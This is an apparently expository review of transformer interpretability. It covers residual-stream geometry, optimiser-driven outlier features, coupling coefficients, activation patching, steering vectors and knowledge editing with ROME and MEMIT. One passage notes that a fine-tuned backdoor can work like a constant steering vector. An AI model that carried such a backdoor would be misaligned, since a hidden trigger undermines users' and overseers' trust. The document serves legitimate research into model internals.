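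In the most informative runs, models were trained with fixed rotations between the stream and the sublayers. When all sublayers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of 3 and the outliers appeared in the rotated vectors, which are in the frame of the weights. With a different rotation at every read and write, the outliers nearly vanished. All these models trained equally well. The outliers seem to arise when many layers store their weights in the same frame, which suggests that the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, causes them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam, the usual optimiser, but did not claim proof.

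Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Its first step turns a gradient of (3, 1) into a step along (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient can produce a step along the original first axis. Plain gradient descent (SGD) steps along the gradient regardless of the axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 less well when the model's parameter space was randomly rotated.

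Two groups then tested Adam directly. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. The model's kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed at that value throughout training with SGD, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

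*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) introduced OrthoAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer, and used it with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient into a random frame, computes Adam's step there and rotates the step back. Some runs also used a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing.

| Optimiser | Gain | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
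| Adam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times longer) | One for all coordinates | Modified | 5 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Standard | 323 | 27.3 |

The first three rows are good evidence that Adam's frame-dependent step causes outliers, and that a model works as well, or nearly as well, without them. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports this with other optimisers. In 130-million-parameter models, AdamW, which treats each weight separately, produced outliers, while SOAP, which works in a rotated frame, largely avoided them.

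But the last two rows show that Adam is not the only cause. Per-coordinate gains scale each axis separately, so it makes sense that they can bring the outliers back. The result for the standard softmax is harder to explain, because the softmax compares tokens and does not act on the stream's coordinates. Most current models have both features, so changing the optimiser alone may not remove their outliers.

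According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both used the Muon optimiser for pretraining. Muon adjusts a weight matrix as a whole, along the singular directions of its gradient, so its steps do not depend on the choice of axes the way Adam's do. But developers usually keep Adam for embeddings and biases (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026), and embeddings write directly to the residual stream. The experiments on small Adam-trained models are therefore a poor guide to how strongly these newer models favour their axes.

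Outlier coordinates are compatible with the freedom to rotate the basis. Such a coordinate can be very important to a model because of the direction it lies along. After a rotation, that direction would matter just as much, though it would no longer line up with a single coordinate. Looking at individual coordinates for hints is reasonable in an Adam-trained model, but a claim about what the model computes should hold in any rotated basis.

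### How strongly one component reads another

The product of a write matrix and a later read matrix is the same in any coordinate frame. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights because they act as if they connected the two layers directly. Under a rotation Q, the write matrix W becomes WQ and the read matrix R becomes QᵀR, so their product WQ · QᵀR is still WR.

In the toy model, the head's output row is (1, 3) and the neuron's read weights are (1, 1), so the virtual weight between them is 1 + 3 = 4. The head's output is 1 and the normalisation divides by 4, so the head supplies (1 × 4)/4 = 1 of the neuron's total input of 2. The embedding supplies the other 1, since (3 + 1)/4 = 1. The virtual weight leaves out the divisor, which varies with the token. But at any one token the divisor is the same for everything a component reads, so it does not affect which writers contribute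 most to that component's input.

Large matrices have large products, so comparing pairs requires a correction for size. Wang generalises a score from the 2021 paper and calls it the coupling coefficient:

C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||)

where ||·|| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Wang's vectors are columns; with row vectors the product is WR and C has the same value. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. For larger components, C² is an average of such squared cosines, weighted by how strongly the writer and reader use each direction. The toy head and neuron have C = 4/(√10 × √2), or about 0.89.

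If the two components are unrelated, the expected value of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. The squared cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed direction is one of the vector's squared coordinates when the fixed direction is used as an axis. The squared coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same expected value, so each averages 1/d. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, chance corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

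Wang folded the normalisation's gains and mean subtraction into the weights and computed C for every connection in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. A head can read through its queries, keys or values, and Wang scored each separately. Averaged over these three types of connection, 70–89% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance, depending on the model. In untrained models, only 2–3% do on either side of chance.

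In GPT-2 small, 65% of the connections between heads through the values are significantly weaker than chance and 25% are significantly stronger, so in most pairs the earlier head writes to directions that the later head's values hardly read. In the Pythia models that Wang followed through training, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, and couplings weaker than chance appeared only after that.

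Most pairs of neurons are about as similar in direction as chance predicts, but a minority are far more similar. Among the 620 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, we would expect 14 to have a cosine of at least 0.2 by chance, but 140,927 do.

These figures show that training arranges reads and writes in relation to one another, as it must if the components use a common frame. They are weaker evidence about particular pairs, because the chance baseline is a random orientation. If many heads used the same region of the stream, most pairs would differ from that baseline even if no two heads had a special connection. Wang therefore drew the map by comparing each pair with others of the same type and distance apart, which is a stricter standard. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible head connections met it. The weights permit these connections, but the model may not use them on a given input.

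This stricter map produced the community of 30 heads whose removal destroyed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's ability to copy from its context. Wang removed the heads by freezing each one's attention output at its average. Doing the same to random sets with equally many heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%, and freezing only the five known induction heads destroyed 60.8%. Wang used the heads' behaviour to choose which community to test, but the weights alone determined which heads were in it. The community included heads that matter to copying and that the usual tests had missed.

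The two-dimensional subspace that induction depends on also comes from the coupling coefficients. Wang summed the squared couplings of all heads to find the ten directions they use most, then kept the two with the most information about position compared with information about token identity. Deleting these two directions destroyed most of the induction ability, whereas deleting random planes destroyed at most 3% of it.

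However, the deletion also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, it raised the loss by 1.6 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about five. In the three Pythia models, it raised the loss by 8 to 10 nats. For comparison, guessing uniformly among some 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of about 10.8 nats. The Pythia models had lost nearly all ability to predict text, so their failure at induction is little evidence that the subspace matters for induction in particular. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that the subspace matters for copying.

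Wang also found that in GPT-2 small, this subspace is nearly perpendicular to the two largest outlier coordinates. Deleting those coordinates instead of the subspace destroyed 57.5% of the induction ability and raised the loss by 4.2 nats. A search limited to the outlier coordinates would have missed the more selective pair of directions. In Pythia-6.9B, the subspace overlaps considerably with the plane spanned by the two largest outlier coordinates.

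### Writing along a neuron's own read direction

A coupling computed from weights is a prediction: if a component writes along the direction that a later neuron reads, the neuron should respond. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested this on a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. He took a neuron in layer 10 and added a vector to the stream at layer 8, without changing any weights. With r for the neuron's read weights and g for the gain, the vector pointed along

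(g ⊙ r) − mean(g ⊙ r)

These are the neuron's read weights after folding in the gain and LayerNorm's mean subtraction. Dividing by the gain instead of multiplying by it, or skipping the mean subtraction, gave a direction that suppressed the neuron.

One of the neurons promotes the word "around". Adding the vector raised the neuron's activation by 24.1 standard deviations, moved "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the model's predictions, and increased the loss by 0.049 nats. To test whether the effect passed through this neuron, Oskin set its output weights to zero and added the vector again. The word then moved only from rank 981 to rank 869, or 112 places instead of 1,084, so about 90% of the movement depended on the neuron. Over twelve neurons, the figure was 86%. It fell to 55% when he estimated the direction from the neuron's activity instead of taking it from the weights. Adding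 a random direction changed neither the neuron's activation nor the word's rank.

The percentages are rough because a small change in score can move a word's rank by a hundred places in the middle of the list but only a few near the top. Oskin also chose neurons whose output clearly favours a single word. Still, the direction came entirely from the weights of a layer-10 neuron and worked when written into the residual stream two layers earlier, which is direct evidence that the two layers use the same coordinates.

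Oskin also tested directions that had no existing meaning in the model, writing a random direction into the stream at layer 8 and installing a neuron at layer 10 that responded to it by promoting an unrelated word. The write alone promoted the word by a factor of 1.1, the neuron alone had no effect, and together they promoted it by a factor of 3.5. Random directions worked better than ones taken from the model's own geometry. The model's stream vectors vary mainly within fewer than 200 of the 768 dimensions, so there is plenty of room for a new signal. A direction can carry information without lying along a special axis, as long as some component reads it.

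Describing two components in mismatched terms can hide a real connection between them. Oskin compared what components write with what later components respond to. He first described the writes through the unembedding and the reads through typical inputs at the later component's layer, and the correlation was −0.02. When he described both in the later component's terms, it rose to 0.28. All these vectors had the same axes, so a shared coordinate system does not guarantee that a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next.

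## Changing activations in the stream

Oskin's experiments used one kind of activation intervention, adding a vector to the stream. Researchers use several others. All of them change a token's stream vector from z to z + δ, but they differ in where δ comes from.

| Intervention | δ | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a steering vector v with strength β | βv | Does pushing the stream along v change the behaviour? |
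| Replace the whole state | z* − z | Is everything accumulated here enough to bring over the other run's behaviour? |
| Replace one unit's write | wᵤ* − wᵤ | How much of the difference between the runs comes from this unit? |
| Set a unit's write to zero | −wᵤ | Does the behaviour need this write? |
| Set a unit's write to its average | w̄ᵤ − wᵤ | Does the behaviour need the part of the write that varies with the input? |

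An asterisk marks a vector from a source run, in which the same model processes a different input. Activation patching copies such a vector into the original run. Ablation removes a write or replaces it with its average w̄ᵤ.

Every intervention requires choosing a layer and one or more tokens. Steering also requires choosing a strength, whose effect depends on the length of βv relative to the stream. Patching requires a source input. Its result concerns only the difference between the two inputs, so researchers usually choose pairs that differ in a single respect.

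A unit may write much the same vector on every input, and later layers have adapted to that constant part. Replacing the unit's output with its average keeps the constant part. Zero ablation removes it along with the part that varies, so the model may fail merely because its stream has become unusual.

### Replacing one write or the whole state

Just after unit u has written to a token's stream, the stream is the embedding plus all writes so far:

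z = e + Σᵢ wᵢ

None of the other units in this sum has read wᵤ, since they belong to earlier sublayers or to the same one. If a researcher replaces wᵤ with wᵤ*, all other terms therefore stay the same, and the stream becomes

z′ = z − wᵤ + wᵤ* = z + (wᵤ* − wᵤ)

Replacing a unit's write is equivalent to adding the difference, δ, to the stream only if δ is added at the point where the unit writes. Everything that follows is then identical. Adding δ two layers later would bypass the units in between, whose outputs might have changed in response to it. In models that normalise a sublayer's output, such as Gemma 4, δ also has to include the change in the normalisation divisor.

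Suppose the toy model has a source run in which the embedding is (3, 5) and the head writes (−1, −3).

| | Stream after the head | Neuron's activation | Final stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original run | (4, 4) | 2 | (8, 2) |
| Source run | (2, 2) | 2 | (6, 0) |
| Original, whole state replaced | (2, 2) | 2 | (6, 0) |
| Original, head's write replaced | (2, −2) | 0 | (2, −2) |
| Original, head's write set to zero | (3, 1) | 1.79 | (6.58, −0.79) |

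Replacing the whole state copies the source's embedding along with the head's write. In a real model, it also copies the writes of every earlier layer at that token, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Replacing only the head's write keeps the original embedding and isolates the head's effect, but produces a stream, (2, −2), that occurs in neither run.

When a researcher replaces one token's state, heads at later tokens may already have copied information from it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for inputs of equal length, replacing the states of all tokens at one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. So does replacing the last token's state after the last layer, because the output depends only on that state. Replacing a single token's state at an intermediate layer is not guaranteed to have this effect. In one of their examples,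 two film reviews differed in two words, and replacing either word's state at layer 2 moved the model's answer about half as far as replacing the states of all tokens there.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used whole-state patching to study how models handle misleading code. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in one consistent and two conflicting versions. In one conflicting version, for example, the function's name mentions odd numbers but its code tests for even ones. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to predict the output. Conflicts lowered their accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average.

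They then patched one token at one layer at a time, and measured

recovery = (m_patched − m_original) / (m_source − m_original)

where m is the gap between the scores of the two candidate answers. A recovery of 1 means that the patch moved the model all the way to the source run's preference. The median best recovery was 1.01 at the changed words, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. At a few tokens in between it was 0.52, around layers 10 and 11.

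The two values near 1 are unsurprising, since the changed words hold nearly all of the difference between the runs in early layers and the last token must hold it near the output. The intermediate tokens are more informative because they show where the information travels, and the typical run had only one. The 0.52 is partly a result of selection, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3 and took the best layer for each.

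### Steering, from GPT-2-XL to recent tests

In 2023, researchers demonstrated activation addition, a simple form of steering, in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 coordinates. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the streams just before layer 6, and subtracted the "Hate" stream from the "Love" stream. They then added five times the difference to the stream at the first tokens of another prompt, "I hate you because". The steered model continued the prompt with "you're a wonderful person" instead of an insult.

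This needed no training and only a few short runs. The experiment shows that steering can work, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers chose the best of three samples for their examples. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not work, and they searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model write French.

Later researchers averaged such differences over many contrasting pairs of prompts and tested the resulting vectors more widely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews tests by Tan and colleagues on two chat models, in which the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs and went in the opposite direction for a significant portion of them. Steering also weakened when the prompt contained additional instructions. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the difficulty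 depends more on the behaviour or the test data than on the model. According to *SteerCheck* (2026), changing only the activations used to build a vector can change whether it works.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a particularly detailed negative result in *Interpretability without actionability*. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that called for action. The model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards. Yet a linear classifier trained on its layer-23 activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

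They tried to make the model act on this information by adding a vector to the last token's stream. The vector was the average activation for flagged hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to unit length. They tested one such vector at layer 23 and another at layer 22. They call the layer-22 edit activation patching, although it adds a vector rather than replacing activations. They also trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and set its 20 most hazard-related features to their average values on flagged hazards.

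| Edit | Missed hazards corrected, of 79 | Flagged hazards lost, of 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-23 direction, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Layer-22 direction, strength 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Layer-23 direction, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Autoencoder features, layer 14 | 0 | 0 |

At strength 1, steering did no better than a random direction. Stronger steering helped, but 60 of the 79 missed hazards remained missed, and Basu and colleagues did not complete a random control at strength 10. Both columns cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether strong steering also caused false alarms. In a second model, suppressing hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of the 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had flagged. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and made it miss 29.

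The evidence that steering failed is stronger than the evidence for a gap between what the model represents and what it does. Basu and colleagues classified answers by keywords, and a refined classifier raised the share of hazards that the unsteered model flagged from 45% to 73%. The 0.982 may also be inflated. A single physician invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would score about 0.83. Basu and colleagues attribute the null result for the autoencoder features to later layers compensating for the edit, but an edit too weak to matter would explain it equally well.

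Broader benchmarks also have gaps. AxBench tests 500 steering targets, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that it checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following. AxBench's developers found that interventions often do worse than prompting on complex concepts. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to concentrate on prompts that respond clearly to steering, so its results show what steering can achieve at best and leave out the failures.

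*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reran AxBench on 50 concepts with a minimum rating for fluency and instruction-following. With a minimum of 1.0, every concept passed and no method lost more than a tenth of its advantage over the unsteered model. Above 1.2, the losses grew sharply and were largest for the strongest methods. No concept passed above 1.7, so strong steering and very good text rarely occur together.

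In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) steered models by multiplying existing activations by learned factors instead of introducing a new direction. Scaling a write w by 1 + α is the same as adding αw to the stream, so it can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a component already writes. On a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, this required 912 learned numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for a separate steering vector at every layer and token.

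On simple tasks, scaling balanced changing the answer against preserving other predictions about as well as learned vectors did. Both generalised poorly. In GPT-2 small, learned vectors scored −0.12 on new prompts of the same form but −2.16 on prompts with a different template (a score of 0 means they always produced the intended answer). Stoehr and colleagues fitted the vectors five times and got different directions each time, so a direction that steers well is not necessarily one the model uses.

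### When part of a state does more than the whole

Between replacing a whole state and replacing a single unit's write lies subspace patching. For an activation a, a source activation a* and a unit vector v, it gives

a′ = a + ((a* − a)·v) v

The patch replaces only the part of the activation along v with its value from the source run. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v to make the patched model give a chosen answer.

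Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that patching a subspace can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals x. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always 0.

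Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The network normally carries x to the output through the third entry, which the patch doesn't change. Instead, the patch uses the difference in the unused first entry to activate the dormant second entry. The output therefore makes it look as if the patch had found where the network carries x, when it hadn't.

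Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them, named a second time, gives something to the other. It should predict the name that occurs once. They patched activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the repeated name. They then measured how much of the score gap between the names the patch removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

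| What they patched at the last token, layer 8 | Gap removed | Predictions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All neuron activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the output matrix uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that three later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

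The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 coordinates, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space to zero. Patching all the activations adds to the stream the difference between the MLP's outputs in the two runs, and this slightly strengthened the correct answer. Patching along the learned direction instead makes the MLP produce an output that occurs in neither run.

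Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to patch because every write at a token goes into it, so no path bypasses the patch. They also found no direction in the stream that all later components ignore. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows their advice to patch there and chooses subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than those with the largest effect.

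In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a good direction can have a large unused part. When they remove this part from (0, 0, 1), the direction that really carries x in the tiny network, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8.

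The tiny network in this counterexample can't show whether the test works. The 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining vector at a length of 0.45, but a patch along a direction requires a unit vector. With a unit vector, the output is 5 again for both the good direction and the illusory one, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the network's hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions, so calling one of them faithful is artificial there. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the stream.

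Wu and colleagues have a better case on the experiments. They treat flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component that removes nearly half the gap is significant, since three such components could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also reasonably object that the directions in a further experiment, on factual recall, may not generalise because each was trained on a single pair of facts. The two groups agree about the stream itself, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction that flipped about 70% of predictions. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-authored both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

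The dispute is part of a wider problem. Patching often creates activations that the model would not produce by itself, like (2, −2) in the toy stream. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured these departures from the model's natural activations for average-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and DAS. They consider a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and misleading if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to confirm the hypothesis. Whether a departure is harmless or misleading depends on the claim a researcher wants to support.

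The problem also occurs in the stream. In the experiment on names, changing the learned stream direction removed 140.7% of the gap, while changing the whole stream removed 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

In the toy example, the final stream is (8, 2) in the original run and (6, 0) in the source run. Suppose an answer's score is the first coordinate minus twice the second, ignoring the final normalisation. Replacing the whole original state with the source state raises the score from 4 to 6. Replacing only the second coordinate raises it to 8, because the first coordinate stays at 8 instead of falling to 6. This larger effect doesn't mean that the second coordinate represents the answer more purely.

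DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such parts. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that changing the final state along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect removed most of the excess. Within the network, changes along learned stream directions had effects even at places where replacing the whole state had no significant effect. A result from a learned direction is therefore convincing only alongside the whole-state result at the same place.

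### Sufficient, necessary and stored

If patching a state from a run with a behaviour into a run without it restores the behaviour, that state is sufficient to restore it, given everything else in the receiving run, but may not be necessary. For example, if two heads write the same signal and either is enough, patching one head restores the behaviour, while ablating one changes nothing. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore leave the question of which components are necessary to later ablations.

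Ablations can make a component look less or more important than it is. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that become active only when another part fails, which can make an important unit look unnecessary. Conversely, removing a direction can damage the model so generally that any behaviour seems to depend on it, as happened when Wang deleted two directions in the Pythia models. A control helps distinguish this general damage from a specific effect. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) reports that removing a 20-dimensional subspace from the stream makes factual recall collapse, whereas removing a matched random subspace leaves it intact.

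Neither tests of sufficiency nor tests of necessity show where a model stores the information it uses. The last token's state just before the output is both sufficient and necessary for any answer, but it holds the result of computations elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues distinguish methods for locating a behaviour from methods for steering it, and successfully steering a behaviour is poor evidence of where it is located. Makelov and colleagues could change the city in which GPT-2-XL placed a landmark by patching one direction in an MLP's activations, even where patching all of those activations had a negligible effect. They use this to explain Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that editing an MLP's weights can change a fact whether or not the model stores it there.

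## Changing weights, and when that equals changing activations

Editing one component's weights affects the rest of the network only through what that component writes. As with a replaced write, the effect at each token is the same as adding a vector δ, the new write minus the old one, to the stream. This is true of any edit, but we learn little from it because δ can be different at every token. To characterize an edit, we need to know how δ depends on the input. If δ is the same for every token and input, the edit has the same effect as adding a steering vector.

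### Biases, output rows and input weights

Let m be the row of all neuron activations at a token, so that an MLP with output bias b writes mD + b. There are three basic ways to edit it:

- Changing the bias by Δb adds Δb at every token.
- Changing neuron j's output row by ΔDⱼ adds aⱼΔDⱼ, a fixed vector scaled by the neuron's activation.
- Changing the weights through which neuron j reads changes its activation by some Δaⱼ, and so adds ΔaⱼDⱼ.

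The table shows the effect of each edit on the toy neuron, first with its usual input of (1, 1), where its activation is 2, and then on a token where its input is (1, −1) and its activation is 0.

| Edit | Shift at activation 2 | Shift at activation 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add (0, 2) to the output bias | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Change the output row from (2, −1) to (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Change the read weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |

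In the earlier example, the row edit has the same effect as adding a fixed vector only when the neuron's activation is 2. Changing the read weights alters when the neuron writes and how strongly, but every resulting shift still lies along the old output row. Zhang and colleagues describe the read weights as the neuron's key and the output row as its value.

Changing attention head h's output block by ΔOₕ adds RₕΔOₕ to the residual stream. Changing its value matrix by ΔVₕ adds PₕXΔVₕOₕ, which stays within the subspace the head could already write to. Changing its queries or keys alters the attention proportions, so the shift depends on the other tokens.

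A weight edit also applies at every token, and later attention heads can combine the resulting shifts. To reproduce the edit with activations, a researcher has to add the right δ at each token. Steering experiments often change the activations at only one token.

### Fine-tuning that amounts to one vector

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and fine-tuning into one formula. A linear layer turns its input x into xW + b. Changing both W and b shifts the output by

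xΔW + Δb

Steering changes only b, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular and efficient form of fine-tuning, changes only W, adding the product AB of two thin matrices. This shifts the output by (xA)B, a sum of a few fixed directions, the rows of B, in amounts that depend on the input. But the formula describes only the output of a single matrix. Models such as Gemma 2 normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so a bias on the down-projection does not add a fixed vector to the stream.

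Xu and colleagues trained changes of each kind in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, multiplied them by a varying factor, and measured preference and utility. Preference is the difference in log-probability between an answer that shows a target trait and a matched answer that shows its opposite. Utility depends on the total probability of the two answers. All the methods gave similar curves, in which preference rose linearly at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near a factor of zero. The methods therefore respond similarly to scaling, but they may still shift the stream differently, since very different shifts could produce the same preference and utility. Utility is also a crude measure, because it falls when the model gives probability to a sensible answer outside the pair.

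*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence that some fine-tuning amounts to adding a steering vector. It examines models that generalise surprisingly far from their fine-tuning data, and finds that in many of these cases LoRA had essentially added a constant vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch had the same effect, even for a backdoor, where one would expect the shift to depend on the input because the model should behave differently only when a trigger is present.

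Some researchers train only the constant part. *Label-free steering* (2026) freezes all existing weights and trains about 100,000 bias parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. After training, each bias adds the same vector regardless of the hidden state.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates can replicate a prompt's effect on a standard transformer. These updates differ for each token, so making a lasting change to the model requires combining them into updates that do not depend on the token, which is the harder part.

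### Solving for the weights that produce a chosen shift

In knowledge editing, researchers first find a shift in the residual stream that makes the model give a new answer, then solve for a weight change that produces that shift. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* chose where to edit by adding noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle" and then restoring single activations from a run without noise. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so the paper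 edits an MLP in the middle layers.

ROME then takes three steps:

1. Record the MLP's activations at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different random beginnings. This gives the key k.
2. Search by gradient descent for an MLP output v that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the down-projection D so that k produces v.

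In row vectors, the last step is

D′ = D + C⁻¹kᵀ(v − kD) / (kC⁻¹kᵀ)

where C measures how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, on ordinary text. Multiplying by k confirms that kD′ = v. At a token with other activations m, the edit shifts the stream by

(mC⁻¹kᵀ / kC⁻¹kᵀ) (v − kD)

The first factor is a single number, equal to 1 when m = k. A rank-one edit is therefore a steering vector whose strength depends on how closely the current activations resemble the key.

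With a single neuron, C cancels. To shift the toy stream by (0, 2) at activation 2, ROME would add (0, 2)/2 = (0, 1) to the output row, which gives (2, 0) as before. With more neurons, C concentrates the change where it least affects the output on other inputs. Suppose two neurons have equal activations in k and are uncorrelated on ordinary text, where the first has ten times the mean squared activation of the second. The second neuron's row then changes ten times as much as the first's.

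*Steer2Edit* (2026) applies the same kind of edit more broadly, converting existing steering vectors into rank-one changes to the matrices that write to the stream. Each change has a direction to write, an input direction that activates it, and a strength.

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands with MEMIT. Because the residual stream is a running sum, MEMIT can have several layers each add part of a shift. MEMIT searches for δ in the stream, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to searching for a change in an MLP's output.

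In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT finds the δ needed after layer 8 and spreads it over layers 3 to 8. With the keys of all new facts as the rows of K and the missing shifts as the rows of R, it changes a layer's down-projection by

ΔD = (C₀ + KᵀK)⁻¹KᵀR

where C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect existing associations. Layer 3 aims for a sixth of δ, layer 4 for a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT has to run the model again after each layer's edit, because the edit changes the keys in every layer above it.

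The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J after 10,000 edits.

| | Edited facts | Rephrased questions | Unrelated facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

### What later tests of knowledge editing found

An edit can produce the intended answer without working like the knowledge it replaces. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, then applied the unembedding to the stream at every layer. "South" (for South Africa) became the top prediction at layer 42 in the original model, while "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24 in the edited one. This is only one example, but the edit looks more like a strong push towards a word than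 a revision of a fact.

A revised fact should also affect answers that depend on it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some of ROME's failures on two-step questions to "hopping too late". If the model works out the first step only in layers after the edited one, it cannot use the edit for the second step. Repeating the edit in several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96%. These figures imply a rise from about 16% to 32%, so most answers were still wrong.

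ROME can also ruin a model with a single edit. Its formula divides by kC⁻¹kᵀ, so the weight change becomes enormous when this number is very small. Earlier researchers had found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues reproduced the failure with an edit meant to relocate China to Antarctica, which multiplied the model's perplexity by 50. Two other edits, one with a longer subject and one with the subject in mid-sentence, did not cause this kind of damage.

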